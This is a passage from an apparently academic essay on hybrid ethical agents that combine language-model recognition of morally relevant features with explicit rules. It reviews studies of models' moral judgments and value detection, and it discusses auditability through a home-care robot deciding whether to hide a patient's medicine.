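More recent models do well on other tests. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues gave 500 short moral cases to people and seven models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the human majority verdict in 88.3% to 88.9% of cases. Agreement among the annotators was 88.1%, though this is a slightly different measure. On cases like these, a hybrid could hardly improve on the verdicts of a language model alone.

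The models' reasons matched people's less well. When people and models judged an act wrong, they chose their reasons from ten principles, such as harm, honesty and keeping promises. Machidon and colleagues measured the overlap by dividing the number of principles that both chose by the number that either chose. If a person picks harm and promise-keeping and a model picks harm and respect, the overlap is one third. For everyday moral cases, the average overlap was 0.42 between two people, 0.35 between a person and a model, and 0.69 between two of the three leading models.

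That matters for a hybrid because its rules operate on the grounds for a verdict. A rule about promises won't apply if the model labels every broken promise as disrespect, even if the model alone would have reached the most common verdict. But people disagree about the grounds too, so a hybrid has no single correct set of labels to match.

High agreement may also depend on familiar wording. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) found that four older models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, tracked people's ratings of 30 moral scenarios well, but less well after slight changes to the wording. For instance, people condemned setting traps for stray cats but approved of setting them for rats, though the two sentences are nearly identical. Correlation can also overstate agreement. A model that rates every act two points more harshly than people do correlates perfectly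 with them but never gives the same rating. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) cites work from 2025 that found only weak agreement with people when researchers used measures other than correlation.

The newest test, reported in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026), concerns motives rather than verdicts. In its October 2026 runs, Claude Fable 5.1 and three other current Claude models played survey respondents and rated people's motives from 1 to 6. If a model understates malice, as the title suggests, a hybrid that relies on its labels will apply rules about malicious acts too rarely.

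None of these studies tested a hybrid. A useful experiment, which nobody seems to have run yet, would give a current model and a hybrid built on it the same new scenarios and let both learn from the same human judgments. It would score the graded predictions as well as the verdicts, since the graded predictions are where Kwon and colleagues found the large difference.

### Agreement, correctness and auditability

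Agreement with people is a popular measure because it's easy to compute. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers on the ethical competence of language models and found that evaluations focus mainly on whether models match human judgments in curated scenarios. A high score means a system predicts the judgments of a certain group of people, who can be wrong.

Jiang and colleagues say that Delphi describes moral judgments and doesn't prescribe them. Its training data came mainly from educated white Americans, and it calls eating with the left hand in India normal, although many people there consider it offensive. It also rejected some statements that particular groups have basic human rights, most often when the group was poor or homeless. Jiang and colleagues added rules to Delphi partly because of the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that principles of justice should sometimes overrule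 widely held beliefs. When a rule overrules such a belief, the system will agree less with the people who hold it.

In the property cases, a developer could raise the hybrid's agreement with people by making GPT-4 overestimate repair costs as people do. This would make sense for a psychologist who wants to model human judgment, but an agent deciding whether to break a window should use the real cost.

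Majority verdicts also hide disagreement. COMETH gets full credit for predicting support for the farmer, just as it would if all 17 people had supported him. But an agent might reasonably act differently when people are divided, for example by asking somebody first.

Kwon and colleagues' hybrids classify acts no better than GPT-4 does, but they are easier to audit. They record which features they used and how much weight each one had, so a critic can dispute the cost of the windows and recompute the result. COMETH's record is just as readable, but it includes an armed attacker whom nobody mentioned. Its weights also depend on which features predict people's verdicts, whether or not those features could justify them. For example, a critic can fairly ask why being near a rural barn should make a shooting more acceptable.

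## How reliably do language models notice what matters morally?

Language models detect moral features well when the text is clear and they are told what to look for. How well they find those features on their own is less certain, because the most encouraging results come from cases written to make the features obvious.

Hybrid agents depend on several abilities, and a model may have one without the others:

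| Ability | Example | Agents that rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting a named feature | Asked whether harm is foreseeable, the model answers yes | GRACE, whose rules name the facts they need, and agents that score a fixed list of values |
| Finding relevant features unaided | Asked what matters in a conversation, the model picks out a mention of a fall | Rosie, the childcare robot, and the hybrid for which GPT-4 chose the features |
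| Labelling consistently | The model gives the same label when the patient words the message differently | All of them |

Even GRACE would benefit from a model that finds features unaided, because it looks only for facts that its current rules mention.

### Detecting a named value

In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) gave language models 1,000 short Russian texts and asked which of Schwartz's ten values each mainly expressed. Across 20 models, the first choice was correct 68.3% of the time, and the correct value was among the top three 89.2% of the time. The best model, Gemma-4-26B, got 85.9% right on its first choice.

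Two people also labelled each text, and they agreed only 62.4% of the time. The best model's higher score doesn't show that it is better than people, because "correct" here means matching a label on which two other language models had agreed. The 611 texts for which both people independently chose that same label make a fairer test. The models averaged only 70.6% on these, so they missed nearly three in ten values that both people had recognised. However, the people had a guide that defined the values, whereas the models saw only the values' names. Most of the models were also small open ones, and leading models might do better.

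In about half of their errors, the models chose a neighbouring value in Schwartz's circle, which is a fairly mild mistake. But some errors ran mostly in one direction. The models mistook universalism for benevolence in 29.5% of cases and benevolence for universalism in 2.9%, so they could read a demand for equal access to care as an act of kindness. They also mistook security for power, and so protection for domination, over four times as often as their general habits would predict.

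Errors in one direction don't cancel out over many decisions, so an agent that used these labels would keep undercounting universalism, whatever weight its developer had given that value. The size of the error also varies between models. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B mislabeled universalism as benevolence 80% of the time, so a developer who swapped one model for another could shift the agent's priorities without changing the weights assigned to each value.

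People often disagree about whether a text expresses a particular value. For *STONIC* (2026), three annotators judged whether each of ten values was present in 200 texts, with a raw agreement of 73.8% and a kappa of 0.42. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.) A small classifier scored an F1 of 0.63 on the same task. For *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026), two annotators agreed much more, with a kappa of 0.81, on 240 texts that GPT-4o had written. GPT-4o may have expressed the values more plainly than other writers do. Either way, a model's detection score is hard to interpret without knowing how well people agree on the same texts.

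### Detecting a named norm

Everyday norms seem easier. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu, 2026) tested five models on 30 short stories about knocking, littering, queueing, punctuality and giving up a seat. The models answered eight questions about each story, such as what the norm was, whether anyone violated it and whether anyone scolded the violator, and then answered the same questions about comic-strip versions.

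| | Text | Pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Average of five models | 95.33% | 83.58% |
| GPT-4o, the best | 98.75% | 92.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick, the worst | 92% | 76.66% |

GPT-4o gave three wrong answers out of 240 on the text version. For the comic strips, the models had to write out the story before answering, and some of their mistakes probably came from misreading the pictures rather than misunderstanding the norm. These are older models, so current ones may do even better, particularly on pictures.

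Median accuracy fell to 75% on the hardest stories, which involved a metanorm, a norm about enforcing other norms. In these stories, someone scolds both the person who littered and the bystanders who let it pass.

The test was also easier than real use because each story centred on a single familiar norm and most of the questions named what to look for. A robot in a patient's home would have to work out for itself whether a norm was at stake, and which one.

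Accuracy also falls when the case is ambiguous, even when the model is given the principle. In *VALCON*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked models whether short exchanges complied with a stated principle, such as not suggesting violent revenge. Doubao, a leading Chinese model, labelled 99.9% of the clear cases correctly but only 86.1% of a harder set. It caught only 72.7% of the hard cases that violated the principle, even though a Doubao model was one of the three whose agreement set the correct labels.

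### Finding the relevant features unaided

In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) report two experiments on what they call moral sensitivity, the ability to pick out the morally relevant features of a situation. In one experiment, six language models and 22 members of the public responded to 12 vignettes from earlier research by listing the relevant features, weighing them, giving reasons and reaching a conclusion. The researchers kept only the best human answer to each vignette, and 590 assessors then compared the answers in pairs.

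For the other experiment, the researchers wrote 12 new scenarios. They removed morally loaded words and hid the relevant features among irrelevant details. They also added answers from professional philosophers, and 586 assessors made the comparisons.

A statistical model turned the assessors' choices into a score, β, for each system, with the public's answers fixed at 0. The chance that an assessor prefers a system's answer to the public's is

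p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β))

The table shows β for identifying relevant features, with this chance in brackets. A dash means no significant difference from the public.

| System | Published vignettes | New scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 (58%) | – |
| o1 | 0.24 (56%) | – |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.17 (54%) | −0.14 (47%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.14 (53%) | −0.35 (41%) |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | – | −0.21 (45%) |
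| Llama 3.3 | – | – |
| Philosophers | Not tested | – |

Four models did better than the public on the published vignettes, and none did worse. On the new scenarios, three models did worse than the public and none did better. Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from slightly ahead of the public to the furthest behind of any model.

The models showed deficits only in noticing features and weighing them. On the new scenarios, no model was significantly worse than the public at giving reasons for the features it had found or drawing a conclusion from them. This is a problem for hybrid agents, which use the language model to notice features and explicit rules for the later steps.

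The comparison has some weaknesses. The two experiments used different stories, and the assessors were mostly North American in one and mostly British in the other, so the added noise may not explain the whole drop. The human answers were the best of several, while each model was judged on its first answer. The assessors rated philosophers no higher than the public, so they may not have been able to recognise a better answer. All six models date from 2024 or early 2025.

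### What a vignette gives away

Snoswell and colleagues give a reason to expect this kind of drop. Of the 69 evaluations they surveyed, 66 used fixed sets of cases, and by their count only one gave models a raw stream of information. In nearly all the others, a writer had already highlighted the relevant features. They compare this to "doing 99% of the work on behalf of the model" and then testing it on the last 1%.

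A vignette about the home-care robot whose patient has been falling might read: "A patient confides that she has fallen twice this week and begs the robot not to tell her family. Should the robot break her confidence?" The writer has chosen the two facts that matter and left out the rest of the day. The words "confides" and "begs" show what is at stake, and the closing question makes the dilemma explicit. Readers also assume that a writer mentions things for a reason, so even a detail described without moral vocabulary would stand out.

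The robot might hear forty minutes about the weather, a neighbour's dog and a sore hip. Somewhere in the middle, the patient says, "I was on the kitchen floor again Tuesday, but don't go bothering Anna with it." The sentence doesn't contain the words "fall", "danger" or "confidence". Before any rule can apply, the model has to recognise a fall, connect it with an earlier one and understand that Anna is the daughter.

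A good vignette score is therefore only weak evidence that a model could do the robot's job. The survey found even less evidence on whether models recognise when they need more information, which only three of the 69 papers tested. The robot would need this skill to ask whether the patient had hurt herself, rather than guess.

### Newer models

*MOREBENCH* (2025) measures how many relevant considerations a model mentions. Experts in moral philosophy wrote over 23,000 criteria for 1,000 dilemmas, and more than a third of them concern identifying relevant considerations. Another language model checked whether the reasoning each tested model generated before its answer met the criteria. Qwen3-235B did best, meeting 69.1% of the criteria for identifying relevant considerations, while GPT-5 met 55.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro met 32.1%.

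These figures probably understate what the models can notice, because outsiders see only a summary of many commercial models' reasoning, and a summary leaves things out. Longer reasoning also meets more criteria, which may be why some small models score higher than larger ones from the same family. Even reasoning that experts wrote to be of high quality averaged only about 0.54 out of 1 on the full set of criteria, so full marks are an unrealistic target. Still, the 37-point gap between Qwen and Gemini suggests that the choice of model could matter a lot.

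*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues, 2026), which shares several researchers with the 2025 experiments, reports a more optimistic result. It introduces MORPH-1K, a test built from 1,000 short cases. Eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, listed the morally relevant features of each case, then did so again with added noise, such as irrelevant details, an unrelated emotional story or somebody's old chat history.

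The researchers compared the lists by converting them into vectors and measuring how closely the vectors pointed in the same direction. Average similarity between the clean and noisy lists was 0.80 to 0.86, depending on the model, while lists for unrelated cases scored 0.57 to 0.69. The noise often changed how many features a model listed, but the researchers conclude that the moral content stayed much the same.

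This is good evidence that current models don't lose the gist of a case when somebody adds clutter. It is weaker evidence that they keep every feature. The program finds the closest match for each feature in the other list and averages the results. Suppose a model lists ten features and each has a match of 0.86. If noise makes the model drop one of them, that feature's best remaining match might be about 0.61, the average for unrelated cases. The overall score falls only to

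(9 × 0.86 + 0.61) / 10 ≈ 0.84

Dropping two features gives 0.81, which is still within the models' range, but a rule-based agent might need one of those features. The researchers also pooled three answers for each version of a case, which hides when a model mentions a feature only some of the time. They acknowledge that their measure may be too coarse to detect some moral changes.

The MORPH-1K cases were also easier than the 2025 scenarios in one important respect. The researchers had removed morally loaded language from the 2025 scenarios, but for MORPH-1K they used a dictionary of moral vocabulary to select cases, rejecting those that scored too low and favouring the clearest examples. The morally relevant features are surrounded by noise, but the words that flag them are still there. The two results are therefore compatible, because newer models may be better at noticing these features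 or the new test may be easier.

Stable answers aren't necessarily correct, since a model that answered "honesty, harm and fairness" to every case would get a perfect stability score. Kilov and colleagues rely on earlier comparisons with people to show that models choose sensible features in clean cases.

### How much depends on the format?

Low scores can mislead too. *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?* (Kierans, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve leading models on arguments from encyclopedia articles on three moral theories. The models had to supply the conclusion from the premises, or the premises from the conclusion. Their F1 scores were only 0.39 to 0.51, but much of the shortfall came from the format of their answers.

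Models often listed several conclusions when the answer key had one. A model that listed four conclusions, including the correct one, had 100% recall but only 25% precision, giving an F1 of 0.40. Models also split compound claims. A model could score zero for stating separately that deception is wrong and that breaking promises is wrong when the key listed them as one claim.

In follow-up tests on five models, telling the models how many premises to find raised Claude Opus 4.5's score on that task from 0.51 to 0.66. With the best format and framing for each model, overall scores reached 0.65 to 0.68. Those figures are optimistic because the researchers chose the best conditions after seeing the results. When they used one improved format for every model, the average rose from 0.51 to 0.58.

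A developer who sees poor recognition in a hybrid agent should try another output format before concluding that the model can't do the task. But the most effective hint, the number of morally relevant features, isn't available to an agent facing a new situation. Format errors can also affect the agent's reasoning, since an extra label can trigger a rule that shouldn't apply, and a compound label split in two may fail to match a rule's premise. A fixed list of labels would avoid the splitting, but the model couldn't report any feature that isn't on the list.

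The test also differs from what an agent does. Kierans and colleagues caution that reconstructing an argument doesn't show that a model can apply a theory to a new case. Models often did as well or better without the source passage, which suggests that they were partly recalling well-known arguments. The study had no human scores for comparison.

### The same situation in different words

Models should also give the same answer when nothing of moral importance has changed. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* by putting short emotional passages, such as a description of a foul smell, before moral questions. In clear-cut scenarios, unpleasant passages made Llama-3.2-3B over 30% less likely to choose the action that followed a moral rule. The larger GPT-4.1's judgments of other people's behaviour mostly did not shift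 significantly, but unpleasant passages did affect its own choices in the clear-cut scenarios.

Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, had models answer three versions of the same scenario from the standpoint of one moral theory. They translated the answers into logical statements and looked for contradictions between pairs. The contradiction rate ranged from almost zero to 78%, depending on the theory and scenario. However, the models were small, with 7 to 20 billion parameters. The versions also sometimes raised slightly different moral tensions, so some of the contradictions may have been reasonable responses to different questions. Others may have been errors in the translation into logic.

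Both studies measured verdicts and reasoning rather than labels. A model could consistently apply the label "the patient is in pain" and still give inconsistent answers about what to do. In that case, leaving the decision to explicit rules would help.

Wu and colleagues come closer to testing labels. They had each model write cases that either complied with a principle or violated it, then label the same cases later without seeing its original instructions. GPT-5.1's labels matched those instructions in at least 99.5% of cases, but Qwen3-Next-80B-Instruct's matched in only 71%. A low match rate doesn't necessarily mean unstable labelling, because in 82% of 200 mismatches examined from across the test, the model had failed to write the kind of case it was supposed to write. The later label was at fault in only 15%.

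Technical choices can change a label even when the wording stays the same. In *STONIC*, running a classifier on a text sentence by sentence, rather than all at once, changed the highest-scoring value in about 18% of cases. The full sets of scores had nearly the same rank order, so the changes presumably occurred mostly when the top values were close. Averaging over many texts also hid the differences, but they can still affect an agent that acts on the top value in a single message.

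A label may also depend on what else the model reads. In *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked ten leading models which of two people was morally better, describing each person by either one act or two. They converted the choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players, and checked whether the ratings of two single acts added up to the rating of a person who had done both.

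The sums mostly predicted the models' ratings of people, explaining 73% of the variation. But every model gave extra weight to extreme virtue. Someone with one outstanding good deed and one minor wrong scored on average 35 points higher than someone with two minor good deeds, although their sums were nearly equal. A 35-point lead corresponds to winning about 55% of comparisons.

People don't simply add up good and bad deeds either, so the extra credit isn't necessarily a mistake. But a developer has to choose how the model scores the acts. If it scores each one separately and a formula adds the scores, the extra credit disappears. If it reads the whole story first, an outstanding deed might also raise its scores for the lesser ones, and the formula would then add scores that already include part of an overall judgment.

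## Is recognising a value already a moral judgment?

Even if a language model labelled every situation consistently, its labels could still contain moral judgments that nobody can inspect. The argument for this worry has three premises:

1. Given the rules, the labels settle the decision.
2. Applying labels such as "coerced", "deceptive" or "sensitive" requires moral evaluation.
3. Nobody can inspect the model's grounds for applying them.

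If all three are true, an opaque part of the moral judgment still affects what the agent does. Adding explicit rules would then have moved the opacity into the recognition step without removing it.

### Noticing as part of morality

Philosophers have made a similar complaint about ethical theories built on principles. In *Moral perception and particularity* (1994), Lawrence Blum argues that a person who reasons well and applies principles impartially may still achieve nothing if they don't perceive the situation accurately.

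Kant's moral test, the categorical imperative, asks whether everyone could act on the principle behind an action, which he called its maxim. But a maxim already contains a description of the action. Vaccarino Bremner (2022), in *Practical judgment as reflective judgment*, retells Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a man who poisons a group of Nazis through their water supply. He can truthfully describe himself as moving his arm, operating the pump, replenishing the water supply or poisoning the inhabitants. A maxim about moving one's arm passes Kant's test, while one about fatally poisoning the inhabitants fails it. A hybrid agent's rules likewise apply to whatever description the recognition step supplies.

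Barbara Herman answers on Kant's behalf that people also have "rules of moral salience", which pick out the features that belong in a maxim, such as the fact that an act is a lie. Vaccarino Bremner notes that Herman doesn't consider these moral rules themselves. People acquire them through upbringing and moral training, so they vary between cultures.

Herman (1997), in *Moral Literacy*, describes a broader learned capacity to acquire moral knowledge and use it in judgment and action. She compares it to musical literacy. Someone who can date the great nineteenth-century operas but can't hear the difference between Mozart and Verdi isn't musically literate. Similarly, an agent with excellent rules about deception isn't morally literate if it can't recognise deception.

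Onora O'Neill, another Kantian, objects that noticing is not yet practical judgment, because someone who has noticed bullying still has to decide whether to intervene. Designers of hybrid agents assume something similar when they use a language model to notice and rules to decide. Vaccarino Bremner replies that seeing a scene as "bullying" rather than "teasing" already suggests that the right response is to intervene rather than laugh it off. Her reply is even stronger for a hybrid agent, because a person who sees bullying may hesitate, while a program with the rule "if one child bullies another, intervene" will act on the label unless another rule stops it.

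### From counts-as rules to learned labels

Some normative systems make this kind of classification explicit through counts-as rules of the form "X counts as Y in context C". In an example from *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, taking an item from a shop without paying counts as stealing, unless the person is the manager.

Neufeld and van Berkel, in *Normative Narrator*, use counts-as rules to guide a simulated taxi in a place where rain can turn into a hurricane. A hurricane counts as an emergency. Being at the shelter counts as being safe, and so does being at home if there is no flood risk. Suppose a hurricane has started and a passenger asks to go east to a hotel, but the shelter is to the west. The program then works as follows:

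1. For each direction, it lists the plain facts, such as the hurricane and whether the taxi would be heading for the shelter.
2. It applies the counts-as rules. There is an emergency, and going west leads towards safety.
3. It derives the obligations. The taxi must be at the hotel, because it has a passenger, and at a safe place, because of the emergency. Since it is at neither, it must also head towards each of them.
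4. It counts violations. Whichever way the taxi goes, it isn't yet at the hotel or at a safe place. Going west adds the violation of not heading for the hotel, and going east adds that of not heading for safety, so each direction has three.
5. It breaks the tie by comparing the values behind the norms. Safety ranks above duty, so the taxi goes west.

For this example, Neufeld and van Berkel left out a rule that suspends the duty to the passenger in an emergency. The program can print the whole chain, so a passenger can see that the detour depends on counting a hurricane as an emergency. How broadly "emergency" applies matters to passengers because the norms reduced the share of trips completed from 98% to 55%, though with them the taxi always headed for safety when it had to.

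Neufeld and van Berkel don't use a language model. If a developer added one to supply the label "emergency", a learned classification would replace the explicit rule. The model could return "emergency" for "the water's over the kerb and they've shut the bridge" without a rule about bridges, and it would recognise many more emergencies than the hurricane rule does. But the record would begin with the label, so a passenger who disagreed would have no rule to dispute.

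The developer's rule also has an authority that the model's label lacks. Grossi, Meyer and Dignum (2008), in *The many faces of counts-as*, distinguish three readings of counts-as statements, from classification in a context to the stronger constitutive rule. A developer who writes that a hurricane counts as an emergency can settle the matter for this taxi, whereas a language model only classifies the hurricane and may be wrong by a standard that nobody has written down.

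### Why developers can't write down every classification

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, discusses a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it's unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. General words have a core of settled cases and a "penumbra" of debatable ones. We can use logic to work out what follows from calling something a vehicle, but not whether to call it one, so someone has to take responsibility for that decision.

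A strict definition doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a judge defines a vehicle as something that normally runs on land, can carry a person and propels itself. The ban would then cover an electric toy car but not a bicycle, whatever the ban's purpose was.

In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, Hart calls this feature of rules "open texture" and gives two reasons for it. Lawmakers can't foresee every combination of facts, and they haven't decided what they want in the cases they didn't foresee. When they banned vehicles from the park, they chose peace and quiet over letting people drive there, but they hadn't decided whether it also mattered more than the pleasure children get from toy cars. Rules of interpretation can reduce the uncertainty but not eliminate it, because they use general words too.

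The developer of a care robot would face the same difficulty. The rule "Putting medicine in food without telling the patient counts as deception" is hard to apply to a patient who asked for exactly that a year ago.

### Do the labels settle the decision?

In the taxi example, leaving out the label "emergency" reverses the decision because the obligations about safety no longer apply. Going east then violates one obligation and going west violates two, so the taxi drives towards the hotel.

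But changing the rules can also reverse the decision. If the label stays the same but duty ranks above safety, the taxi also goes east. Once either the labels or the rules are fixed, the other settles the decision, so the labels don't account for all of the moral judgment. Sometimes both together still leave more than one option, as when GRACE's rules permitted both reporting a risk of self-harm and not intervening.

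Labels have a special role because the rules usually stay the same from one case to the next. If an agent treats two patients differently, the reason must then be a difference in their labels or in whatever breaks ties. A family that wants to know why a robot respected one resident's refusal but not another's would need to see the labels and how any ties were broken, as well as the rules.

Take a harder case. A carer asks a home-care robot to stir a crushed heart tablet into a patient's yoghurt and not to mention it. The patient has dementia and has pushed the tablet away twice today. The robot has three rules:

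- if a medicine is due, give it
- if giving it would deceive the patient, don't
- if the patient can't consent and the medicine is essential, give it, secretly if necessary

The rule about giving medicine that is due has the lowest priority. Now compare three robots that all label the act as deceptive and the medicine as essential:

| Robot | Label for the patient | Rule with the highest priority | Decision |
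|---|---|---|---|
| A | Can consent | Inability to consent | Doesn't hide the tablet |
| B | Can't consent | Inability to consent | Hides the tablet |
| C | Can't consent | Deception | Doesn't hide the tablet |

Robots A and B have the same rules but label the patient differently, while B and C share the same labels but rank the rules differently. A and C act the same way for different reasons. A would have hidden the tablet if it had labelled the patient as unable to consent, whereas C wouldn't deceive her even then. A relative could see this difference in the robots' records, but not just by watching them.

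This is an advantage over asking language models only for a verdict, which wouldn't show whether they disagreed about consent or about deception. But one disagreement is easier to challenge than the other. The patient's family can read C's ranking and argue against it. They can also see that A and B differ over consent, but they can't see what in the patient's behaviour led either model to its label.

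### Does applying a label take moral evaluation?

Some labels are descriptive, such as that the tablet is in the yoghurt, that the patient is in the kitchen, or that she has pushed the tablet away twice. People who approve of hiding medicine and people who find it outrageous can agree on all of these. They can also agree that someone has made an explicit request, such as "don't tell my daughter".

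A carer who hides a patient's tablet in yoghurt and the patient's son may not agree on whether this is "deceptive". The carer might see herself as making the tablet easier to swallow, while the son points out that his mother thinks she is eating plain yoghurt. They may also disagree about what counts as "care". The carer wants to protect the patient's heart, but the son may think that caring for his mother includes respecting her refusal of the tablet.

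An act can be both deceptive and caring. If the recognition step returns both labels, the rules weigh them, but if it has to choose a single main value, it does part of the weighing before any rule applies.

"Can consent" is partly a medical fact. A doctor can find out whether the patient remembers what the tablet is for. But somebody also has to decide how much she must understand before her refusal counts. A stricter standard does more to protect her health but leaves her less free to refuse. If a language model returns "can't consent", it has applied some standard, even if nobody chose one.

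Hart's argument about open texture shows that classification can take judgment, but not that the judgment is moral. Classifying a borderline case sensibly requires some view of what the rule is for, and Hart points out that this purpose needn't be moral. A poisoner whose victim survives, for example, can think that he ought to have given her a second dose. In an ethical agent, though, the rules have moral purposes. To decide whether the yoghurt is a case of deception, someone has to ask what is wrong with deceiving patients and whether the same thing is wrong here.

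Even plain labels may depend on a rule's purpose. Lon Fuller, who disputed Hart's account of meaning, imagined a military truck in perfect working order that serves as a war memorial in the park. Schauer explains in *Vehicles in the Park* (2008) that the truck is a vehicle in ordinary talk, but Fuller thought nobody could tell whether the ban on vehicles covered it without considering the ban's purpose. The label "explicit wish" can raise a similar problem. A patient who shouts "get out!" during a nightmare has used explicit words, but a rule about respecting wishes probably isn't meant to cover them.

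Such cases don't make every label evaluative. Hart warned against preoccupation with the penumbra, and most requests are as easy to recognise as most vehicles. He also noted that firm rules work well when one feature nearly always outweighs the other circumstances. His example is killing, where the exceptions, such as self-defence, are few and fairly simple to state. By contrast, the moral importance of hiding medicine depends heavily on the circumstances.

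A language model might also apply a moral label without evaluating anything itself. An anthropologist can report which foods a community considers unclean without sharing the belief, and a model could predict which acts most people would call deceptive. But the label would still express those people's moral evaluation. Herman points out that people absorb their society's values as they grow up, and that some of these values come from unjust institutions. A model that predicts people's labels would reproduce those values along with the decent ones.

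### When the same fact counts the other way

Using only descriptive labels isn't a complete solution either, because the same fact can count against an act in one situation but not in another. Vaccarino Bremner gives an example from the philosopher Jonathan Dancy:

- If you cause someone pain, you are doing something wrong.
- If the pain is a legal punishment for a recognised offence, you aren't.
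- If the court convicted that person unjustly, you are.

Dancy uses such cases to argue that moral judgment depends on noticing what matters in context, not on general principles. A program with default rules can handle this example by giving each exception a higher priority than the rule it limits. But each exception needs a new label, and the labels become more evaluative. "Causes pain" is close to a plain fact. Applying "recognised offence" requires some knowledge of the law, and applying "unjustly convicted" can require a moral judgment about the trial or the law itself.

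The yoghurt case develops in the same way. The patient doesn't know about the tablet, which counts against giving it to her. If she had earlier asked for her medicine to be hidden, that may remove the objection, but perhaps not if her family pressured her into asking. The robot then has to recognise whether she was coerced, and "coerced" is one of the labels that caused the original problem.

### Can anyone inspect the grounds?

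Human moral perception is partly opaque too. John McDowell describes a kind person's sensitivity to what a situation requires as "a sort of perceptual capacity". Kind people don't have to classify what they do as kind, or even have the concept, as long as they see the act as "the thing to do". A good nurse may notice that a patient is frightened rather than stubborn without being able to explain how. If a hospital trusts her judgment anyway, it may seem unfair to reject a language model's judgment because its grounds are hidden.

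However, a colleague can ask the nurse what she saw, and describe a similar patient to find out whether she would judge that case differently. If she accepts that she made a mistake, the colleague can reasonably expect her to remember it.

Testing also works on language models, and in one respect it works better, because a tester can change a single detail in a description and run it a thousand times, which would be impractical with a nurse. Questioning works less well, because the reasons a model gives may not be the ones behind the label, and an admission of error in its output doesn't change its weights. The nurse's explanation can also be wrong, so this is a difference of degree.

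A model's grounds for applying a label are therefore at least partly open to inspection. Tests can show that the label "can't consent" becomes more likely when a description mentions dementia, even if the patient clearly understands the decision. That pattern would be a good reason to distrust the label, but it wouldn't show why the model applied it to a particular patient.

The nurse is also responsible for her judgment. Hart describes two ways the law assigns that responsibility when a standard is vague. A legislature may require an industry to charge a "fair rate" and let an administrative body specify what that means, perhaps after hearing arguments from both sides. When the law requires "due care", it lets people judge for themselves what precautions to take, and a court may later find that they took too few.

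A care home could use both methods. A doctor could assess whether the patient can consent to this treatment, and the robot would receive the result as a fact. The robot could apply the label "deceptive" itself, and a reviewer could correct it afterwards. Neither method reveals the model's reasons, but both make a person responsible for how the robot uses a moral word. Nobody takes that responsibility if the language model alone labels the patient as unable to consent.

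### Where the argument holds

The argument that recognising a value is already a moral judgment mostly fails for descriptive labels. A model can mishear a patient or overlook her request, but these are factual errors that someone can check against a recording. The moral step from the facts to "deception" can then be a counts-as rule that people can read and change. Open texture limits this approach, because the developer's rules won't fit every case.

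When a model returns an evaluative label such as "deceptive" or "can't consent", it has already made part of the moral judgment, and the record contains the label but not the reasons for it. How to rank deception against a patient's inability to consent can still be an explicit choice.

Choosing which values the agent has labels for is also a moral judgment, and somebody usually makes it before the agent starts working with patients. A robot may have a label for deception but none for humiliation. If people wrote the list of labels, this judgment needn't be opaque, because anyone can read the list and object. But if a patient felt humiliated, the robot's record of the case won't show it, because it had no label for humiliation.

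Tsu (2020), in *Is Moral Perception Essentially Rule-Governed?*, argues that no finite list can cover everything that might matter morally. The colour of your shoelaces normally doesn't matter, but it does if you promised your girlfriend to wear yellow ones on a date. One could reply that the promise matters, not the shoelaces, so the label "breaks a promise" would be enough. Tsu answers that a person sincerely committed to keeping promises can still fail to notice the shoelaces after a long day. A short list can therefore cover a huge range of situations, but only if the recognition step connects each unexpected detail to the right label.

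An agent's list of concepts can also grow. Vaccarino Bremner draws on Kant's distinction between determining judgment, which applies an existing concept to a case, and reflective judgment, which starts from a case and looks for a concept to fit it. An agent with a fixed vocabulary can only apply the concepts it has. In GRACE's therapy example, a human adviser made the reflective judgment by objecting to one decision and adding the concept of foreseeable harm.

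A language model could also suggest new labels for people to review before the agent uses them. If the model chose new labels for every message, nobody could review them in advance, and the choice of what the agent can detect would become as opaque as the labelling.

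## What can an auditor check, and how can the recognition step be made checkable?

Suppose a therapy assistant stays silent about a patient who then comes to harm, and an auditor has to find out why. The auditor starts with the audit trail, which records the assistant's labels, the rules it applied and the conclusions it reached. There are four things to check, and the trail settles only one of them:

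| Check | Does the audit trail settle it? | What else the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Does the decision follow from the labels and rules? | Yes | A program to rerun the rules |
| Do the labels fit the situation? | No | The original messages and someone to read them |
| Does the agent's vocabulary omit something important? | No | Someone to read the messages without seeing the list of labels |
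| Why did the model choose a label? | No | Tests of the model itself |

The auditor checks the decision by rerunning the rules on the recorded labels. This requires the rules the agent used for that decision, because every correction to an agent like GRACE changes its rules. The rerun doesn't explain a choice that the rules left to a neural module.

The auditor can check the labels only if the assistant stored what it read. If the audit trail begins with the label "no foreseeable harm", the auditor has nothing to compare it with. Storing the messages is easy, but it means keeping some of a patient's most private writing.

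To check the vocabulary for missing labels, a few people could read a sample of messages and write down whatever seems to matter before they see the agent's labels. If several of them mention humiliation, for example, and the agent has no label for it, the vocabulary has a gap.

### How one wrong label travels

In GRACE's therapy example, the corrected rules rank reporting harm above protecting privacy. Suppose a patient writes that they are going to the park to hurt themselves, but doesn't say what they want the assistant to do. The table shows what happens if the language model applies or misses one label.

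| | Model applies "harm is foreseeable" | Model misses it |
|---|---|---|
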